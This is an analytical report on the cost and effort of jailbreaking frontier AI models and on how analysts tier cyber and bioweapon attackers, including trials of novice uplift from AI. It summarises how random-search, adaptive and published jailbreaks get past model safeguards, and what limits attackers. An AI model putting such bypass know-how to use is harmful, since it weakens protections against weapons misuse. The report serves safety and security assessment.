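The same $14,200 figure appears wherever the search found nothing, for all four models and both kinds of attacker. But under the formula, an attacker who drops a bad candidate after eight attempts should pay far less per failure than one who always makes 103, and the models' prices per attempt differ. So it is safer to treat $14,200 as the limit of what this test could measure than as a price for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

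FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold compares this bound with the $58 average, which comes from a different method. When both figures use the screening attacker's prices, the bound is 69 to 139 times the price for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true gaps could be larger, since nobody knows how far the costs for the two strongest models exceed the bound.

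The bound also applies only to this way of searching. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that an automated attack had beaten Anthropic's classifiers, among the strongest in use, for about $330 and 660,000 queries. The attack triggered a great many flags, and AISI ran it on accounts exempt from bans. Anthropic has since added defences against it, so $330 isn't the price of beating Claude Fable 5. But the attack shows that a method that learns from each response can cheaply beat safeguards that random search would have almost no chance of beating.

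### Newer models

Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since July. The security company Gray Swan tests new releases with jailbreaks drawn from public competitions, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7% on chemical weapons requests and 6.2% on biological weapons requests. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% on chemical weapons requests.

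If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 18 attempts on the Google model and 71 on the OpenAI model. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, which are for universal jailbreaks, but they suggest that strong existing jailbreaks still occasionally work on the newest closed models.

Finding a way past the safeguards of some open-weight models takes hardly any searching, and once someone has published a working jailbreak, the next attacker pays only for the model's answers. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, got harmful help on 0.3% of requests when they asked directly and on up to 99.4% when they added the same short piece of text to every request. FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *Security Stress Test* (2026), found that a public jailbreak written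 for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged, and that low-skill attackers succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

### Hours of expert work

AISI instead measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the earlier model comply with biological misuse requests. Getting past the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

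The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The figure compares two unnamed models, and AISI doesn't say that they came from the same developer. In a talk on the same work, Davies, who leads much of this testing, put the time at about 30 minutes for one developer's latest model and five hours for another's. Part of the 40-fold gap could therefore reflect differences between companies, although AISI also credits new layers of protection that several companies had added.

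The difference between domains is just as large. On a single model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI attributes this gap to where companies put their effort, since some filters cover only one category of request and a strict filter on biological weapons requests would disrupt fewer legitimate uses. Greater capability by itself contributes little to a model's resistance. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

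Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", and the number needed depends heavily on who does the work. AISI's testers do this full time, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. As of February 2026, its testers had found a jailbreak for every model they had tested. FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict that record, because AISI's experts can adapt to a model's responses, while FAR.AI's candidates were fixed.

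At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours of work raises the cost from about $17 to $700. A criminal group or a determined individual could easily afford that. Finding someone who has the skill and is willing to help would be harder.

### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI's prices cover what an attacker pays the AI company for answers. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, described a test deliberately not the hardest possible, and the programme's summary puts the cost at under $300 per jailbreak in API credits (prepaid access to a model). The figure assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. According to FAR.AI, a simple web search turns up some of the components in about 15 minutes, but it takes skilled people to build a program that combines them, runs them and scores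 the answers.

The February attack shows how large the missing labour cost can be. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. If that researcher earned $200,000 a year, three weeks of work would cost about $11,500, roughly 35 times the cost of the queries.

Accounts are another expense. AISI notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban. If a company flagged half of the 660,000 queries and closed each account after 1,000 flags, the attacker would use up 330 accounts. At $10 each, the accounts would cost ten times as much as the queries. The real number depends on how well the company links suspicious requests.

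An attacker also risks being caught. Even on Grok 4.5, a random search tries about 16 candidates on average and sends at least eight dangerous requests with each, so the company receives well over a hundred requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks from one customer. A researcher with permission can ignore this risk, but someone planning a real attack might rationally give up even when the next attempt would cost only a few cents. No published price includes this risk, and it probably deters cautious professionals more than impulsive amateurs.

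The prices also don't depend on whether the answers are right. FAR.AI required answers to be specific enough for a specialist to assess, but didn't have specialists check their accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, a loss called the "jailbreak tax", and newer work suggesting that the loss disappears as models become more capable. AISI likewise found that the answers it got with universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Developers therefore shouldn't count on jailbroken answers being bad, even if a novice can't spot the occasional wrong one.

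Two jailbreaks that cost the same can give an attacker very different capabilities. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. It would grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A cost to jailbreak mainly reflects how hard it is to find one, not how easily other people can use it afterwards.

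### Are AI systems making the labour cheaper?

AI models can clearly do some of the work that people would otherwise have to do. The first stage of FAR.AI's test ran 1,500 candidates on four models and 40 requests, producing 240,000 answers. At one minute per answer, a person would have needed 4,000 hours to read them, or about two years of full-time work. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, scored them instead. The team also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the test requests and the scoring guides, which shows that an attacker with one unguarded model can use it against a better-guarded one.

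Cheaper models further reduce the cost of writing candidates and judging results. If people did this work, it would cost far more than the target's answers, which cost nine cents each. The attacker still pays the target company's price for every answer.

There is less evidence that AI can replace the expert who invents a new jailbreak. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* covers AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success. It also covers jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems. An attacker who searches for jailbreaks on a private copy of an open-weight model spends almost nothing per attempt, and no company sees the failures. Both methods could cut the hours that AISI measures, but direct measurements of the saving are scarce.

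However, the July results show that skill still helped in mid-2026, at least compared with an automated search that didn't learn as it ran. An experienced person did 12 times as well as random combination, which needed no judgement, on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as well on Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI's attack did learn as it ran and needed no human once started, but it took months of expert work to create.

How much work the next attacker has to do therefore depends heavily on whether the people who build such tools share them. AISI withheld its code and some details of its method, and FAR.AI gives its unredacted results only to governments, AI developers and established security researchers. A criminal group that built an equally good tool might sell it, and the buyers would need money but very little skill.

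## How do cyber threat analysts sort attackers into tiers?

Whether a jailbreak costs enough to deter an attacker depends on the attacker's resources. Computer security analysts faced the same problem long before language models existed. No organisation can afford to stop every attacker, so it decides on the strongest one it intends to stop and buys enough security to do that. To make this decision, it needs actor tiers, which rank possible attackers by skill, money, time, staff and equipment.

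Tiers let people agree on what it would take to keep out a given type of attacker, such as a criminal gang, even if they disagree about how dangerous a model is or how much security they want. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asks what an organisation would have to do if it wanted to protect a given secret against an attacker of a given capability. It leaves the organisation to judge whether the secret is worth the expense.

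### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts hacking operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Google DeepMind's safety policy refers to this scale. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote the definitions with the theft of AI models in mind, but they would fit most kinds of hacking. Each row below describes roughly the most capable operation at that level.

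| Level | Staff and skill | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies |
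| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Attackers in higher tiers also have better equipment. An OC1 attacker starts with none, an OC3 group has major attack infrastructure, and a state at OC4 or OC5 can also provide legal cover and intercept communications.

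From OC1 to OC5, the staff grows a thousandfold and the budget a millionfold, but the steps are uneven. The budget limit rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so a gang with $50,000 and one with $1 million are both in OC3. RAND describes the levels as thresholds on a continuum and doesn't claim that attackers fall into five natural groups.

The levels rank individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. According to RAND, the leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they prioritise most. The same intelligence agency might therefore target a company with an OC4 or an OC5 operation, depending on how badly it wants what the company has. Few states can run OC5 operations at all. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations,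 which is less than the maximum budget for one OC5 operation, though that budget would be spread over several years.

To turn the levels into a security standard, RAND listed 38 attack methods and asked experts how feasible each was for attackers at each level. It then assigned the defences against each method to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use it. Eight methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but not for OC4 or OC5, so a company that wants to stop only criminals does not need the defences against them.

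The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, which is unsurprising because states hide their best methods. The scale is therefore least reliable for the most dangerous attackers.

The ratings also describe a single operation. RAND points out that when many operations at one level are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. A company that is fairly safe from any one criminal group may therefore still be breached if many groups try. If 50 independent operations each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and the same arithmetic applies to repeated requests to a model.

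### Using, finding and creating weaknesses

An older scheme ranks attackers in six tiers, mainly by what they can do to a computer system. It comes from *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. Attackers in Tiers I and II use publicly known weaknesses. Those in Tiers III and IV can find new ones. Tiers V and VI consist of states that can create weaknesses in otherwise secure products, for example by altering the hardware before delivery.

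The board's example of such an operation is from the Cold War, when Soviet agents replaced one part in each of sixteen IBM typewriters that ended up in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The new part looked the same but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a Soviet listening post. The United States learned of it only through a tip from a friendly intelligence service, and even then about 25 engineers had to work six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the alteration.

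The board recommended a different policy for each pair of tiers. Ordinary defences can stop Tiers I and II if they are done properly. Against Tiers III and IV, fixing known weaknesses isn't enough, so the department also has to prepare to limit the damage. Nobody can fully keep out Tiers V and VI. The board relied on deterrence against them because the only attackers at that level are a few states with a lot to lose. Threats of retaliation don't work on terrorists or lone attackers, so the department has to be able to keep them out.

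Even the US military could not afford to protect everything against the top tiers. The board suggested protecting only a small core to the highest standard, perhaps 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds. An AI company can likewise concentrate its protection on its most dangerous capabilities, but it can't deter a state as the military can.

A third scheme ranks skill alone. STIX 2.1 is a standard format in which governments and companies exchange information about attackers. OASIS Open (2025), the standards body that publishes it, defines seven levels of sophistication. They line up roughly with the board's tiers:

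| STIX level | What the attacker can do | Closest board tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs tools without understanding them and can't aim at a chosen target | – |
| Minimal | Uses well-known scripts and relies on others for the tools and the plan | I |
| Intermediate | Uses existing toolkits proficiently and plans the attack | Between I and II |
| Advanced | Builds tools to exploit publicly known weaknesses | II |
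| Expert | Attacks unknown weaknesses and builds tools from scratch | III |
| Innovator | Works in a well-funded team that finds new weaknesses and invents new kinds of attack | IV |
| Strategic | Plants weaknesses in products or supply chains on behalf of a state | V |
| – | Combines hacking with a state's spies and military forces, on a large scale | VI |

The agreement between the two schemes is weak evidence that attackers fall into these groups, because the STIX definitions of "expert", "innovator" and "strategic" repeat the board's descriptions of Tiers III to V almost word for word.

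OASIS Open rates attackers' skill separately from their resources, because a brilliant hacker may have very little money and an unskilled one may have the resources of an organised crime ring. But the highest levels of its skill scale depend on more than skill. An "innovator" is typically well funded, and only states count as "strategic". Someone who invents new attacks alone and without money has an innovator's skill but doesn't fit the rest of the description.

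### Which tiers does AI help?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two assessments of how AI changes the cyber threat. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), concluded that AI was lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers such as novice criminals, according to Digital Watch's summary, *UK NCSC*.

The NCSC's 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, also covers more capable attackers. According to Intertek, a testing and assurance company, the NCSC expected that by 2027 attackers with the skill to adapt AI models for the task would find and exploit more zero-days (weaknesses that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). The NCSC also expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a weakness and the first attacks on it. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports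 that the NCSC thought attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI for familiar work such as researching victims and developing malicious software.

AI helps novices do work they couldn't do alone and helps skilled teams find new weaknesses faster. The shorter delay after disclosure matters most for the lower tiers, because they depend on public weaknesses that defenders haven't fixed yet. Both assessments predate the models of 2026, so they are a better guide to the kind of help each tier gets than to the amount.

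### Attackers who have not acted yet

Much everyday security work starts from what investigators have seen attackers do, rather than from tiers. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to carrying out the final objective, and defenders try to interrupt the attack at any stage. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues attackers' tactics from real incidents, and its sister catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

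Zhang argues that such frameworks work for investigating an incident but not for deciding whether to release a model, because the people who might misuse a new model haven't done anything yet. A catalogue of past attacks doesn't include the novice who would give up today for lack of skill but might succeed with next year's model.

The two approaches overlap. ATT&CK influenced RAND's list of 38 methods, and RAND included a method mainly when it had evidence of real use. Analysts can therefore take methods from records of past attacks and use the tiers to describe who else might be able to carry them out.

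Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes instead of one rank. Five attributes have five levels each and the sixth, infrastructure, has four, which gives 12,500 possible profiles.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S) | Prompts existing products | Runs a model independently | Builds software around models | Alters a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs |
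| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None | Knows the concepts, follows instructions | Has some expertise, can plan | Works and solves problems unaided | Has mastery, innovates |
| Organisational capacity (C) | One person or a tiny cluster | About 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Self-controlled, built for the purpose | Large, lasting facilities | – |
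| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

The domain in the second row is whichever field the harm requires, such as hacking or biology.

Zhang based the money bands on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. The upper end has few cases, and Zhang calls the top band preliminary.

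The evidence for the time bands is weaker. For terrorism, Zhang used records of how long plotters prepared, which existed for 272 of 1,360 cases in a US dataset. For hacking, the available figures show how long intruders stayed in a network before they were noticed, with a median of 14 days in 2025. These figures exclude preparation time and depend on the victim's alertness as well as the attacker's patience. Zhang therefore treats both sets of figures as rough proxies.

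### One profile, filled in

One of Zhang's worked examples is a criminal group of five people who want a quick profit. Its profile is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. The members can build software around an AI model but know only the basics about their targets. They have an informal leader, their own infrastructure and between $50,000 and $1 million. They plan to finish within a week. Zhang suggests that a test designed around this group should measure whether a model speeds up research on targets and supplies the expertise the group lacks.

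The group has no obvious place on RAND's scale. Its budget fits OC3, its time horizon fits OC1, and its headcount falls between OC2 and OC3. In such cases, RAND advises readers to choose the level that fits best and then adjust their defences.

With sampling attacks, the mismatch affects how many attempts the group can make. At 10 cents each, $50,000 buys 500,000 attempts, but to use them all within a week, the group would have to send almost one every second. A limit on how fast each account can send requests might stop the group long before its money ran out, and a single rank based on budget would not reflect that.

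Zhang's other example is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, with less than $1,000 but several months to spare. The researcher scores higher than the criminals on domain knowledge and time, and lower on everything else. Zhang's objection that "moderately capable" would cover both and hide the difference between them is fair. But the matrix doesn't show which is the stronger attacker, since neither is ahead on every attribute. A developer that must name the strongest attacker it will stop still has to decide which attributes matter most for the harm in question. RAND's single scale is therefore more useful for setting a security standard, while Zhang's matrix is better for designing a test.

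Filling in the matrix also takes judgement. Zhang describes the criminal group as having "intermediate" fluency with AI, which is the name of level S2, but scores it S3. The group also gets I3, the level for attackers who control their own infrastructure, although it rents its infrastructure. The graduate researcher has used little beyond consumer chatbots, which seems to fit S1, but Zhang assigns S2. Zhang checked the matrix against published criteria for a good taxonomy. It would be more informative to have several analysts score the same attacker independently and see how often they agree.

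### Tools move between tiers

Attackers can buy or copy skill, although all of these schemes treat it as something an attacker has. The Defense Science Board reported in 2013 that ready-made attack toolkits cost between $40 and $4,000 and let almost anyone exploit a known weakness that the defender hadn't fixed. STIX has a separate label for companies that develop and sell attack tools, usually leaving buyers to choose the targets. States also hire criminal groups to act for them, and the board warned that this gives middle-tier groups access to higher-tier capabilities.

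Techniques spread to lower-tier attackers even when nobody sells them. In the 1970s, a superpower's intelligence service was secretly altering hardware. By 2013, according to the board, criminals routinely fitted altered card readers to cash machines to steal customers' data.

The best-known case in software is WannaCry. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools that most analysts trace to the US National Security Agency. A month later, someone used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, so this tool went from a richer state to a poorer one, but once it was public, ordinary criminals could use it too.

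WannaCry also shows how a leak can put an attack within reach of lower tiers. Finding the original weakness took the skill of Tier III or above. But Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, so WannaCry was exploiting a known weakness, which the board would place in Tier I or II. Routine updates would have protected the victims. Publishing a jailbreak likewise lets lower-tier attackers use it. Estimates of what each tier can do therefore need regular updating, and RAND notes that its own feasibility scores apply only to the time when it made them.

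Attackers in lower tiers can also pass what they steal to those in higher tiers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the computers or engineers to use a stolen AI technique can sell it to someone who has them. An organisation that wants to keep a secret from a state must therefore also keep it from amateurs.

States often use simple methods. The board observed that the most capable attackers use the simplest technique that will work, which keeps their best techniques secret and lets them hide among the many less skilled attackers. The Defense Department's red teams, which attack its networks to test them, invariably got in with simple Tier I and II methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted security experts about AI companies, and the experts judged that attackers at every level, including OC1, could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems,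 and could deceive employees.

A crude attack is therefore poor evidence that the attacker is an amateur. An AI company that sees thousands of clumsy requests from one account can't tell from the method alone whether they come from a student or an intelligence agency. Stopping crude attacks is still useful against both, because a state that can no longer get in with them has to spend more and risk exposing a technique it would rather keep secret.

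## How do biosecurity analysts sort attackers into tiers?

Biosecurity analysts usually start with hands-on expertise, meaning what the attackers can do in a laboratory. They also consider staff, budget and time, the main factors in RAND's scale for hackers.

Biosecurity analysts start with skill because it is scarcer than material. A nuclear weapon needs material that few facilities produce and that governments can guard. Biological agents occur in nature, and people with modest resources can grow and alter them with common equipment, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks policy experts often miss this difference because they reason from the nuclear case. According to the university's summary of her work (2024),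 acquiring the knowledge is a bigger obstacle than acquiring scarce materials. Attackers with money can buy equipment and time to practise, but they can't quickly hire a team that has done the work before.

### What instructions leave out

Much of this expertise is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. A written protocol gives quantities and timings but may not convey what healthy cells look like, or the small habits that make an experiment work for one person and fail for another. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that even an error-free answer from an AI model has this limit, because it is also a set of written instructions.

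Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not know they have it and can pass it on only by working alongside someone for a long time. Some is spread across a team so that no member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Some is embedded in an organisation's routines. Instructions also need adapting to each new site because equipment, supplies and staff differ.

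Zhang sets out the three categories of attacker that Ouagrham-Gormley drew from this in 2014:

| Category | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | A general education | Any specific or practical expertise |
| Sub-expert | Advanced theory and expertise in a relevant discipline | Practical experience of developing weapons |
| Expert | Advanced theory and practical experience of developing weapons | – |

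By this definition, a virologist with twenty years of laboratory experience is a sub-expert. AI companies and the people who run trials usually call anyone with a doctorate in biology an expert, so the same person can fall into different tiers in different documents.

The categories also leave out how well an attacker can use AI. In 2024 Rose, Moulange and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a scheme that includes this. According to Zhang, it separates individuals from groups and rates each on four abilities: doing AI research, training large models from scratch, customising existing models, and doing biological research.

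Separating skill with AI from skill in biology matters because the two often belong to different people. A programmer may be able to retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing but not be able to carry out anything it suggests. An experienced biologist may know no more about AI than how to type questions into a chatbot. A group can combine both skills, and it can also build up the shared knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley considers essential and that no individual can build alone.

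### Two programmes that test the ranking

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had laboratories, scientifically trained members and a lot of money. It spent far more on sarin alone than RAND's budget limit for leading state-sponsored hackers, so a ranking by budget would have placed Aum near the top. But investigators have linked no deaths to its biological attacks, although its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

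Aum succeeded with a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones despite having the same wealth for both, so a lack of money probably didn't cause the biological failures. A lack of practical skill is the most likely cause, although poor material contributed. The anthrax bacteria that members released in Tokyo in 1993 came from a harmless strain. The case also shows that the three categories are coarse. Aum's chief chemist and chief biologist had both been graduate students in science, which would make both sub-experts, but only the chemist's work led to a weapon that killed people.

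Unlike Aum, the Soviet programme had state protection and tens of thousands of staff, including experts in Ouagrham-Gormley's strict sense. It still had trouble reproducing a finished weapon at a second site. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, the plant took five years to produce it. Staff there filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of testing. The resulting weapon differed from the original. Another plant also needed the designers of a smallpox weapon on site before it could make that weapon.

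The difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge between teams, which neither money nor documents could replace, delayed the Soviet programme but didn't stop it. The programme had years to spare, which a covert group usually doesn't have. Ouagrham-Gormley cites both programmes as evidence that the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity can make people halt work, move equipment and perhaps destroy some of their stock. This interrupts the long shared practice that builds expertise.

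Two cases can't establish how much skill is enough, and both programmes were meant to produce weapons that would kill on a large scale. Someone with a smaller aim might need to master fewer stages.

### How quickly can a beginner learn?

In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak objected in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate how long the skills take to learn.

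| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes and keeping work sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment, scale or organisms | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

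Some biosecurity analysts argue that the simplest routes to harm require only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. These analysts think a lack of laboratory experience would delay a determined beginner by weeks or months.

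The disagreement with Ouagrham-Gormley is partly about what the attacker wants to achieve. Jia and colleagues consider the production of a pathogen. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from programmes that also had to scale up production, keep the agent stable and build a way to spread it, and each stage needs its own skills. Both could be right, because a beginner might learn to grow something dangerous within months and still be years from a working weapon. However, the estimates in the table are professional judgements, and only trials with real beginners can check them.

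### Written tests

The best-known written trial of novices came from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities in early 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

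Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy did the question-and-answer tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks. Each of them worked either only with models or only without them.

The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is actually an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The effect is large, but novices with models still got most answers wrong.

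Novices with models beat specialists who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets where the two groups were compared. The specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time, which may have given the novices an advantage. On most sets, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with its help. On one set of molecular biology questions, for example, it scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%.

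Novices did no better with the models on a long virology design task, scoring 53% with them and 58% without. The organisers suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, so nobody needed to search for it. If so, much of the models' value on the other tasks may have been in helping novices find the right information.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from an analysis of participants' comments, and anyone whose questions were never blocked would have had nothing to report.

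The AI Security Institute found a similar effect when non-experts wrote protocols for recreating a virus. They were almost five times as likely to write a feasible one with the help of models as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A novice with a feasible protocol would still have to do the laboratory work.

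### Laboratory tests

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of physical work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

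Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols or teaching. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

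Before the results came out, the organisers compared their own assumptions with those of outside forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
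| Organisers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't prove that models don't help.

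Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

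After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is more likely than none, but the range includes no effect and some reduction in success.

The earlier pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory was far smaller. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it succeeded. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot provides little evidence of what beginners could manage alone.

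### Why the written and practical results differ

Every step of a laboratory procedure must succeed, and help with one step does not make the others easier. If a model raises a novice's chance of making a correct plan from 20% to 80%, but the novice carries out a correct plan successfully only 5% of the time, the overall chance of success rises from 1% to 4%. A written test of planning would show a gain of 60 percentage points. A laboratory trial with 77 people in each group would produce, on average, about one success without the model and three with it, too few to tell the groups apart.

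The two kinds of test also require different skills. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Specialists write such questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for analysis. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn more from watching a task than from reading about it.

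The models also gave bad advice, so tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on how participants chose which pieces of DNA to join, a planning step in the DNA task that required no manual skill. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had also requested extra pieces, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method.

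That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If everyone who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes. The real number would probably be lower, since the people who planned correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, the reanalysis attributes some of the novices' failures to the models' answers rather than to poor lab skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

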